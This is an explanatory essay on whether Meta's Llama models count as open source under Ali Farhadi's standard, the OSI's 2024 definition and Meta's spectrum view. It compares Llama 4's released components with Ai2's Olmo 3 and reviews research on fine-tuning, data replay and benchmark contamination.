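# Ali Farhadi's case against calling Llama and other open-weight models open source

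## What does Meta release with Llama, and what does it keep back?

Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) from July 2023 to March 2026, argued that Llama, Meta's family of free language models, is useful but not open source. His reason was that Meta publishes the finished model but withholds the data and code that produced it.

Farhadi researched computer vision as a professor at the University of Washington. In 2015 he joined Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up a year earlier, to start its vision team. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a start-up that ran deep learning on the user's own device. Apple bought it in 2020, and Farhadi went on to lead Apple's work on next-generation machine learning. On 20 June 2023, the institute announced that he would return as chief executive on 31 July (AI2, 2023). In his statement that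 day, he said he wanted a place where "data, algorithms, and models are open and available to all". Four weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 and called it open source, so his standard predates that release.

### What each stage of training leaves behind

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, its weights. Developers make one in stages, and each stage leaves something that they can publish or keep. Olmo 3, the family of models that Ai2 released in November 2025, is a convenient example, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage. (Farhadi is a co-author.)

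To build a model, a developer first collects text, much of it from the web, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to train on. For Olmo 3, this left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. The team repeated some documents and left others out, so nobody could rebuild the mix from a list of sources alone.

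Pre-training is the next stage and the longest. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training code compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The code also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which a researcher can resume training or train the model differently. Ai2 followed the main run with two shorter ones, the first with more mathematics, code and question answering, and the second with more long documents. The three runs took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model. They produce a base model, which can continue a text but is a poor assistant.

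In post-training, Ai2 fine-tuned the base model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training code rewards good attempts. Each step has its own dataset and code. The team also scores candidate models throughout to choose between training recipes. This evaluation produces a suite of tests, the code to run them, and software that removes test questions from the training data.

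To run a model, a user needs only the final weights and a short program, which is why open-weight models are useful. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but keeps the training data, and usually the training code, private. A fully open model also comes with the data, training code, checkpoints and evaluations. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the blog post that launched the model family, calls the complete set the "model flow".

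### Llama 4 beside Olmo 3

Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the newest Llama on Meta's developer site. The Llama column below draws mainly on two sources. One is the *Llama 4* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database founded by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The other is Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, an item-by-item audit from December 2025. The Olmo column follows Ettinger and colleagues.

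| Component | Llama 4 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Download, after accepting Meta's licence and giving personal details | Download |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Absent | Download, for every stage |
| Pre-training data | Described only: total size and broad kinds of source | Download, both mix and pool |
| Post-training data | Absent | Download |
| Data-processing code | Absent | Download |
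| Pre-training code | Absent | Download |
| Post-training code | Absent, apart from examples for users' own fine-tuning | Download |
| Evaluations | Results described; no evaluation code in the repository | Download, both tests and code |
| Record of the training run | Described only: GPU hours, hardware type, emissions | Download, as training logs |

Meta discloses some information about its training data. The two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, were trained on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens respectively. The data came from public sources, licensed sources and Meta's own services, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant. But Meta earned credit for only five of the twenty items about data in the Stanford audit: how it acquires data, how its web crawler works, which of its own products it draws on, how it notifies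 their users, and how much data it used. It did not name any public dataset or licensor, describe its filtering, or give the share of any language or subject.

Meta used to disclose more about its training data. In Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), the open-policy advocate Alek Tarkowski notes that the paper on the original Llama listed the data's sources, while the Llama 2 paper had a single vague sentence about them. Tarkowski suspected, reasonably, that Meta had come to see the data as a legal liability. Meta gave a different reason in a Q&A about Llama 2, saying that the data mixes were "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons".

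Meta publishes a good deal of code around Llama, but the word "code" covers several things. In the same Llama 2 answers, Meta promised "starting code for pre-trained" versions, meaning code for using a model it has already pre-trained, not code for pre-training one. In the Llama 2 repository, the European Open Source AI Index found a minimal example for loading and running the model, and no code for training, fine-tuning or evaluation. For Llama 3.1, Dingemanse (2024), one of the index's makers, again found only scripts for running the model. (His remarks on that model's data are less reliable, because the descriptions he quotes are Meta's descriptions of Llama 2.) The Llama 4 repository has the same limit. Meta publishes fine-tuning examples in a separate repository, the Llama Cookbook, to which its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* directs developers. On pre-training, the Llama 4 model card (the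 summary sheet that accompanies a model), as reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* catalogue page, mentions only "custom training libraries".

Meta has published code to run and adapt Llama, but it appears not to have published the code used to pre-train it.

### The licence is a separate matter

Suppose Meta published every missing item tomorrow. Llama would still come with a licence that limits who may use it and for what.

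The best-known limit in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* applies to large companies. A company must request a separate licence, which Meta may grant, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. The threshold dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. It affects very few companies, and because users are counted only once, at release, a start-up that passes 700 million later would keep its rights to that version.

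Other terms apply to everyone. The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work, among other things. Some of the prohibitions affect ordinary businesses. An electric company, to use Meta's example, may not use Llama to manage a city's grid. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who trains another model on Llama's output and distributes that model must start its name with "Llama". The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter and banned training other models on the output.

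Meta does not license the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. They may not build with these models on their own account, but they may use a finished product that contains one. An EU resident who works for a non-EU company may also use the models on the job.

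The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, thinks these terms disqualify Llama as open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objects that the Llama 3 licences discriminate against certain users and restrict fields of use, both of which the definition forbids. The OSI adds that this is clear without its newer definition for AI systems. It also writes that the licences exclude any person in the EU, which overstates a restriction on multimodal models. Meta does not quite defend the label in its own FAQ, where it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

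Llama has missing components and a restrictive licence. These are separate failings, and a model can have either without the other. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has a true open-source licence, but Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that only the weights are public. For BloomZ, a 2023 model, the BigScience research workshop published the training code and documented the data in detail, but put the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Olmo 3 has neither problem, and Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, credits the OLMo family with permissive licensing for weights, data and code.

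Farhadi's complaint is about which components Meta releases. But the traditional definition of open source does not cover training data, as Open Future pointed out in 2023. Tarkowski held that the licence alone disqualified Llama 2. He wanted the rules to change, but held that secrecy about data did not yet count against the label. On that reading, Farhadi was right that Llama is not open source, but his reason was not part of the existing rules.

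### Open-washing and the 2024 survey

Critics think Meta was open-washing, which means calling a product open, or open source, when it lacks what the term promises. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) was the fullest early attempt to measure the practice. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who wrote it, were particularly worried about the draft of the EU's AI Act then in circulation. The draft excused models under free and open licences from some documentation duties, so a company could gain a legal advantage by putting an open licence on its weights and disclosing little else.

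They examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. They scored each on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, scientific papers, licences and means of access, giving one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. Ai2's OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat scored highest among the text generators. Roughly the bottom third offered little more than weights. Meta was in the lower ranks, along with Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral. They concluded that Llama 2 was "at best open weights" and closed in almost every other respect, and that Llama 3 was no different.

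The scoring is crude in one way, which the authors acknowledge. All 14 dimensions carry equal weight, so a peer-reviewed paper counts for as much as the data behind the base model. For Llama 2 this hardly matters, because it did badly on data, code and papers alike. A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to cite the survey in Farhadi's support is that its authors regard openness as a matter of degree, and call a simple division into open and closed a gross oversimplification. They back him on the facts about Llama, then, more than on the idea of a single line that a model either crosses or does not. (They are not wholly consistent here. Comparing BloomZ with Llama 2, they write that only BloomZ "can substantially claim open source status".)

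In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source developers, including Ai2, deserve no special treatment in law. He was in-house counsel at Ai2 until January 2025. Despite his argument, he too puts Ai2 among the "mostly open" developers and Meta among the "mostly closed".

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe how the leaderboard behind the survey, which they launched in July 2023, grew into the European Open Source AI Index. On 27 August 2026 the index listed 123 systems, apparently from most to least open. OLMo was fourth, after YuLan, Apertus and BloomZ. Llama 4 was 86th, Llama 3.1 was 89th, and Llama 2, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3 were all below 100th. The exact places mean little, since long runs of neighbours in reverse alphabetical order suggest many ties, but the distance between OLMo and Llama is too large for ties to explain. Two other Meta releases, the speech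 recogniser Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM, were 16th and 17th, some seventy places above Llama 4, so Meta can publish a good deal more than weights.

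## Why does Farhadi say Llama is not open source, and do his reasons hold?

In late 2023, before his first recorded verdict on Llama, Farhadi defined an open model in a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He described openness as a spectrum, on which a model is more open the more of it outsiders can obtain, inspect and modify. He used "open" only for a model released in full, with its training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. He called a model "closed" if its developer held back information that is key to understanding how it was made. Read strictly, that definition makes Llama closed, but he did not say so. He mentioned Llama only in a footnote, as an example of an AI model.

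He also told the senators that Ai2 released its own models, where possible, under a licence that restricted certain uses. The OSI objects to Llama's licence partly because it restricts uses, but Farhadi's standard was from the start about which components a developer releases.

In June 2024, Farhadi argued for full release on stage in New York. He said that researchers need the training data to evaluate a model properly, and that openness makes AI safer in the long run, according to Axios's *Allen Institute CEO*. The article also contrasts Ai2 with Meta, but in Axios's words rather than his. That August, he spoke about the Llama models in The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*. "We love them, we celebrate them, we cherish them," he said, before adding that "they are just not open source".

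Farhadi explained his reasons most fully on 2 October 2024, at a conference held by the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona. Asked whether Llama is open source, he said no, because he did not know what had gone into it and could not fork it halfway through training (Madrona, *IA Summit 2024*, 2024). He also called Llama powerful and the move to open weights a step in the right direction. He mentioned "open washing", but when the moderator asked if he embraced the term, he said he was only quoting people in the media. In February 2025 he told the Associated Press that open-weight models such as Meta's "are great", but that open source means having access to "every part of the puzzle".

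Farhadi praised open weights each time he discussed Llama. He complained about the limits on what a person can do with weights alone, and researchers have since tested most of his claims about those limits.

### Forking a model partway

Forking a software project means copying it and developing the copy in a new direction. Farhadi told the Associated Press that people should be able to use "part of it, half of it, all of it". With Llama they can use only the finished model. To fork it from halfway through training, they would need a checkpoint from that point, the data that came next and the training code, and Meta publishes none of these.

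This matters only if an earlier checkpoint is sometimes a better starting point than the final one. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found such a case in OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights. The base model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But when checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final one did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens. The paper's explanation is that long pre-training makes the weights more sensitive, so the same amount of fine-tuning does more damage.

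The effect may be limited to small models, since a 7-billion-weight OLMo showed no sign of it when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the team controlled for this only in experiments on far smaller models. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, but without the intermediate checkpoints, nobody outside Meta can test whether an earlier one would fine-tune better.

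Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give a stronger reason to want an earlier checkpoint. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of pre-training, a phase called the cooldown, and anyone who fine-tunes the finished model has to raise it again. Kotha and Liang compared this with one continuous run that added the specialist text during the cooldown. To match the continuous run, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about ten times as much specialist text for computer code, six times as much for mathematics and three times as much for instruction following. Their models were tiny, at 150 million weights, but they still asked developers to release a checkpoint from before the cooldown.

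Being able to fork a model partway through training is useful, and Llama's users cannot do it. But this ability is a less convincing test of whether a model is open source. A programmer who publishes only the current version of a project's source code has still released open-source software. Farhadi conceded at the Madrona conference that software concepts do not carry over exactly to models.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

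Farhadi also said that fine-tuning Llama beyond a certain point makes it worse at other things. He added that, according to recent work by others, mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning data reduces the damage. Researchers call the damage catastrophic forgetting and the remedy replay. He was right about both, but that doesn't mean the user needs the original pre-training data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this on a Llama model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and trained it to minimise a sum of two terms:

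total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on replayed text

In their most effective version, the second term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have drifted from those of the original model, and λ sets how heavily drift counts. Since Meta has not released Llama's data, they tried two substitutes for the ordinary text, Olmo 3's training data and text that Llama produced when given only the marker that opens a document. Either substitute almost eliminated forgetting, as measured on three tests of science and general knowledge. But when they trained Llama to predict the Olmo text with no penalty for drift, it forgot more than it did without replay.

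They also ran the comparison on a small model whose pre-training data they had, and again text the model had generated protected it about as well as the real data did.

Replay can even help with the new task. In Kotha and Liang's small models, adding replay was equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much specialist text, though only 1.09 times as much for computer code. Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models, again using public data in place of Meta's. Replay improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%.

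The substitute datasets worked well, so this is the weakest of Farhadi's reasons for insisting on the original data, though nobody knows how much better Llama's real data would have worked. He could fairly reply that one of the substitutes was Ai2's own. Even a single published corpus is useful to people working on models whose data is secret.

### Gaps left by pre-training

At the Madrona conference, Farhadi said that users of frozen weights are "at the mercy of those model trainers". If the trainers left out some kind of data during pre-training, he said, "you're pretty much doomed", whatever you do afterwards.

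O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a direct test in *Deep Ignorance*, although their purpose was safety. They wanted an open-weight model that nobody could easily turn into an adviser on biological weapons. They pre-trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after filtering out documents on sensitive biology for some of them. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial gaps in their knowledge.

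This supports Farhadi, with two qualifications. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as pre-training, so a user with far more data might close the gap. The filtered models could also answer questions on the missing subject when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, so a user who can look up the information may not need a model that has learned it.

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, studied a common commercial decision: when a company with a small specialist dataset should use it in training. They pre-trained OLMo-1B on 200 billion tokens of Dolma, Ai2's published corpus, with and without a small share of specialist text, and then fine-tuned every model on the specialist text. They tested chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each. The models pre-trained with specialist text always did better.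 On proofs, a 1-billion-weight model pre-trained this way beat a 3-billion-weight model that was trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning. Replay, which mixes general pre-training data into fine-tuning, did not close the gap.

But loss (the model's error in predicting held-out text) differed by only 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On tests of skill, the gains reached six percentage points in mathematics and four in music theory. "Doomed" is too strong a word for a deficit of that size. The team works at DatologyAI, which sells data curation for training, so it has an interest in finding that early data matters. Kotha and Liang also found that late training can make up much of the deficit. By changing only the last stage, they got all of the available improvement for computer code, about two thirds for mathematics and a little under half for instruction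 following.

Some of the developer's choices do seem impossible to undo with only the final weights. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained for very long has almost no spare capacity, so it can learn new material only by losing old material, even with replay. The developer decides both the size of the model and the length of the training run.

### What Ai2 built on Llama's weights

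The best evidence against Farhadi comes from his own institute. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) announced Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made from the base version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Ai2 used the same three post-training steps it later used for Olmo 3, ending with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It used 256 GPUs and none of Meta's data. The resulting model beat Meta's instruction-tuned version on many standard benchmarks, and Ai2 reported that it matched or surpassed GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's models had already beaten Meta's versions at two smaller sizes.

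So a capable outsider with only the weights improved on Meta's post-training of its own model. That is much more than Farhadi's remarks about Llama would lead a reader to expect.

Tülu 3 does not refute Farhadi on gaps in pre-training. A model trained on the web has already encountered mathematics and instruction following, so Ai2 was improving skills Llama already had. Tülu 3 405B also does not meet his definition of open source. The model carries Meta's licence, and nothing is known about the base model's pre-training data, according to the *Tülu* entry in the European Open Source AI Index. Ai2 nevertheless called it the largest model yet trained with a "fully-open recipe", although only the post-training was fully open.

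### An example from genetics

Farhadi gave science as an example of where weights fall short. He told the Associated Press that some disciplines search for things like a gene structure, and that there is "only so much you can do" by fine-tuning a model trained on text. A laboratory might, for instance, have 30 million tokens of gene sequences and want a model that can analyze them.

The laboratory could start from Llama's final weights. Llama's vocabulary consists mostly of pieces of words, so the laboratory first adds tokens for stretches of DNA. It then raises the learning rate again and continues pre-training on the sequences, mixing in some ordinary text so that the model keeps its English. For that text, it has to find a substitute for Llama's original training data or generate some with Llama. Last, it fine-tunes the model on questions about genes. *LLaMA-Gene* (2024) describes a model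 built in much this way from DNA, protein sequences and English research papers. The method works, but the laboratory cannot find out how much genetics was in Llama's training data, or whether that data included the sequences it is using as a test.

The laboratory could instead start from an OLMo checkpoint saved before the final cooldown. It would still have to extend the vocabulary, but it could resume Ai2's original run with the same code and text, using genes for 1% of the tokens. Baek and colleagues tried this schedule with music notation. They took a checkpoint at 180 billion tokens and trained it for another 20 billion, of which 1%, or 200 million, were music. With a music dataset of 30 million tokens, the model was trained on each piece six or seven times and ended up better than a model trained on music from the start. With only 3 million tokens, it went through the dataset about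 67 times and overfitted badly. The laboratory can also search the OLMo data for its test sequences.

A third option is to train new models from scratch. *Omni-DNA* (2025) did this with OLMo's architecture, training models of 20 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion letters of DNA. Of the three options, this is the closest to Farhadi's stated hope that scientists would train their own models. However, it appears to have used OLMo's design but not its weights or data, and Llama's design is public too. For a subject so far from ordinary text, a tested recipe and working training code may be more useful than the weights of any existing language model.

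### Evaluating a model without its data

"Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation," Farhadi said at the Axios event. A model may do well on a test because it can reason, or because the test was in its training data, and a user who cannot see the data cannot easily tell which. (His complaint at the Madrona conference that evaluation is unscientific was a different one, about careless comparisons between benchmark scores.)

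Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show what outsiders can learn once they have the data. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for test questions, including ones reworded too heavily for a text search to find. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and Ai2 has since corrected this. Ai2's own filter for test questions would have caught under 6% of the reworded ones.

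To measure the effect on scores, they then added reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, to fine-tuning data at about the rate such duplicates occur naturally, four in every 10,000 items. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on MuSR questions the models had not seen in any form.

Nobody outside Meta can search Llama's training data for test questions. This is the strongest of Farhadi's reasons, and also the one that has most embarrassed Ai2, because openness let someone find test questions in Ai2's data but did not keep them out. The reason concerns published benchmarks, though. An evaluator who writes new questions and keeps them private can learn a good deal about a model without seeing its data.

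Ai2 has built a tool for a related purpose, OLMoTrace, which finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025; Farhadi is a co-author). The system sorts every position in 4.6 trillion tokens alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a typical answer takes about four and a half seconds.

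The tool is useful for checking where a phrase may have come from, but it does not explain why the model wrote it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. It is also easily disrupted. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in code snippets were renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at tracing passages of more than 15 tokens.

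### Scrutiny and safety

Farhadi's argument about safety is the hardest to test. He asked the Axios audience whether they would rather face a threat that only a handful of people could fix, or one that "millions of experts" could work on. He made the case again at the Cerebral Valley conference in New York on 27 June 2024. According to Newcomer's *Android Moment of Open Source AI* (2024), he argued that only open source can ultimately assure security, because developers were deploying AI on a massive scale with "such a shallow understanding" of how it works.

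Jonathan Frankle of Databricks, a data and AI company, was on the same panel. He also strongly supported open source, but said he had sometimes held back features because of how people might use them. "There are risks in open-sourcing," he said. "We have to balance that."

The main risk is that a release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and that users can remove safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone earlier safeguards designed to resist tampering. Farhadi's millions of experts can fix the next version, but someone who wants a model without safeguards can keep using the copy they already have.

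This is a serious objection to releasing weights, but it applies to Llama as much as to OLMo, so it gives Meta no reason to publish the weights and withhold the data. Farhadi's standard depends on how much the data adds once the weights are out, and here he has a reasonable case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the benefits of openness depend on whether developers share data, code and documentation as well as weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material from their pre-training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked, which outsiders could check if they had the data.

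Publishing the training data also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like OLMoTrace makes it easier to find any copyrighted, personal or toxic text in it.

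## Where did he stand on the Open Source AI Definition of 2024?

On 28 October 2024, the OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), its first definition to set conditions on training data. Farhadi welcomed it that week as a step in the right direction. But a developer can meet the definition while keeping some training data private, and a model released that way is not open source by Farhadi's test.

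### What the definition requires

The OSI began with four freedoms borrowed from the free software movement. Anyone must be able to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For ordinary software, people need the source code to do this. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative requires three things instead:

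- Data information: a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.
- Code: all the source code for processing the data and for training and running the system.
- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings.

The definition requires data information, code and parameters to be released under terms that the OSI approves. It mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters "might include", so a developer could comply without releasing them. Users who wanted to fork the model partway through training would then have to retrain it themselves first, which was one of Farhadi's complaints about Llama.

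The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes according to what the law allows. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which others can inspect while it stays available, and where to get obtainable data, which may cost money. They may withhold unshareable data, such as personal medical records, but must describe it in detail.

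The FAQ is stricter than the definition itself, which requires only a list of the publicly available data and where to get it. A developer could meet that requirement by publishing a list of links, some of which would eventually break.

### Why it does not demand all the data

The OSI's main reason is that laws allowing a developer to train on data often forbid sharing it, and the rules differ between countries. All Things Open gives the example of the EU, where copyright exceptions allow training on protected works but not redistributing them.

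While the definition was still a draft, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which discusses cases where requiring the training data would be awkward. The Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, though it appeared to be legal to share in Japan. The OSI asked whether such a requirement would make Pythia open source only in Japan, and whether Pythia would have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline. The OSI thought Ai2's Dolma had the same legal uncertainties, but nobody had sued Ai2 yet. In federated learning, a technique for protecting privacy, developers never assemble a dataset they could publish.

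The OSI also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its training data. This argument rests partly on a vote in early 2024, when four groups of volunteers examined BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 and Pythia and chose which components people need to use, study, modify and share each system. The OSI reports that the vote rated training code "required", data-processing code "likely required" and training datasets "maybe required". The organisers set the cutoff just above the datasets, so the definition would not require them. They admit that this choice was arbitrary and that they wanted to see whether such a definition would still exclude Llama. Some participants objected that voting was the wrong method and that the selection of volunteers was biased.

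The replay experiments on Llama partly support the OSI, since substitute text worked well. But the definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and outsiders can't use substitute text to check whether the original data contained test questions. The OSI itself calls training data important for study. It can more easily defend the exemption for training data on legal grounds than by claiming that users don't need the data.

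### OLMo passed and Llama 2 failed

Volunteers also tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. OLMo passed, along with Pythia, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

This was a rough exercise, and most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation. The OSI also changed its mind about Falcon, which it had earlier said would fail under any licence for lack of data information. It describes the results as a learning exercise and does not certify individual systems. Still, Llama 2 failed even though two of its four reviewers worked for Meta. The gap between what Meta and Ai2 publish is also wide enough that a more careful review would probably not have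 reversed either verdict.

### What Farhadi said at TechCrunch Disrupt

Two days after the release, Farhadi discussed open AI at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. Meta had withdrawn from the panel, Data Phoenix (2024) reported, which left him with Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. (Data Phoenix places the panel on Wednesday, 30 October. A listing of the recording, TechCrunch's *The increasing support and advantages of "open" AI* (2024), carries the previous day's date.)

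According to Data Phoenix, Farhadi largely agreed with the definition as a step in the right direction, but wanted the Open Source Initiative to refine some details and less common scenarios. His example was a developer who uses a proprietary model to generate data and then includes that data in an open-source system. Data Phoenix paraphrases his views on the definition and does not quote him.

A paraphrase cannot show how warmly he spoke. He had also used nearly the same phrase about Llama in August, when he told The Economist that Meta's models "are stepping in the right direction" just before saying they were not open source. The phrase is praise, but it does not mean he thought the definition had gone far enough.

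There is no sign that Farhadi or Ai2 formally endorsed the definition. Neither appears among its supporters at launch or in the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*. That list does include EleutherAI and LLM360, whose models met the definition, as did Ai2's OLMo. Endorsement was voluntary, so their absence is not evidence that Farhadi or Ai2 opposed it.

Less than four months later, he told the Associated Press that the test was access to "every part of the puzzle". That test has no exception for data that a developer cannot legally share, such as medical records, so read literally it is stricter than the OSAID. But he was answering a general question in an interview edited for length, and he may not have been thinking of such data.

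The interviewer also asked Farhadi why so few developers share their data. He guessed that some of the data was a little questionable, and that companies regard it as their real intellectual property. The OSI includes neither reason among its examples of good reasons to withhold data, so his position and the OSI's are closest on companies that simply prefer secrecy.

### Meta's answer

Meta rejected the definition the day it came out. A spokesperson told The Verge, "There is no single open source AI definition," in a statement that Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reprinted. The spokesperson argued that older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models, and said Meta would keep working with the OSI.

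The Economist had reported Meta's objections in August. Meta disliked a pass-or-fail test and appeared to think a spectrum of openness better suited models that are so costly and complex to develop. It also argued that only a few models met the OSI's definition, and that none of them was state of the art.

Farhadi had described openness as a spectrum in his statement to the Senate forum. The disagreement is over how open a model must be before its developer can call it "open source". The AI Alliance, an industry group, sets a much lower bar than he does. Its proposed working definition requires little more than a suitably licensed model with technical documentation, and it covers both Llama and OLMo. Other critics of the OSAID have made a similar case, pointing to thousands of Llama derivatives as proof that people can fork a model without its training code (OSPO Alliance, 2025). Ai2's own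 Tülu 3 is a good example of such a derivative.

Meta's point about the state of the art was a fair warning that developers might ignore the definition. It doesn't show that Llama is open source, because a model's performance is unrelated to how much of it the developer has released.

Sources disagree about whether Meta still called Llama open source at the time. Data Phoenix wrote that Meta had stopped marketing Llama as open source and now preferred "open" or "open weights". But Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), published the same week, says that Meta still claimed the term, as does GZERO Media. In the statement, the spokesperson disputed the OSI's definition without applying any label to Llama. In December, a Meta vice president, Manohar Paluri, spoke of "the open route" in an interview at a Fortune conference (2024). Meta had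 probably not given up the label, though it may have been using it more carefully.

Meta's explanation for withholding the data had also changed. It had cited competition for Llama 2, but by October 2024 it was citing safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). SiliconANGLE suspected that copyright lawsuits and the use of Facebook and Instagram posts were bigger reasons.

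### Three models under three standards

The standards differ most clearly on a model whose data the developer describes but does not release. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. It publishes the weights, all the code and a complete account of the records, including how it selected and labelled them, but cannot publish the records. The OSI wants such a model to count as open source because another hospital could build an equivalent one from its own patients' records.

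| Model | OSAID 1.0 | Farhadi's test | Meta's spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fails on data information, training code and licence | Useful, but not open source | Open to a degree, and in Meta's view enough |
| OLMo | Passed the volunteers' review | Open source | More open than Llama |
| The hospital's model | Passes, if the law really does prevent sharing | Not open source, read literally | Between the two |

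Farhadi's test is harsh on the hospital, which has published everything it was free to publish. But people outside the hospital would have to trust its description of the records, and could not check whether they include the cases used to test the model.

### Too weak or too pure?

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) because it allows secret training data. He argued that for a neural network, the training data is the source code. He suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the "open source" label had co-opted the OSI. He accepted that medical data posed a real problem, but proposed calling models trained on it "open weights" instead.

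Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that companies like Meta were vehemently opposing the definition, and that a developer must release all the data it can legally share. Meta did oppose it, which makes the charge of co-option hard to defend. Schneier's proposed name is also a problem because it would put the hospital's model in the same category as Llama, whose developer publishes neither the training code nor a proper description of the data.

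His underlying objection is stronger, and others shared it. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, was among the OSAID's first critics (FOSS Force, 2025). The Free Software Foundation, as quoted by the OSPO Alliance, would call an application built on private medical data "nonfree" but thinks that using it could be ethically excusable.

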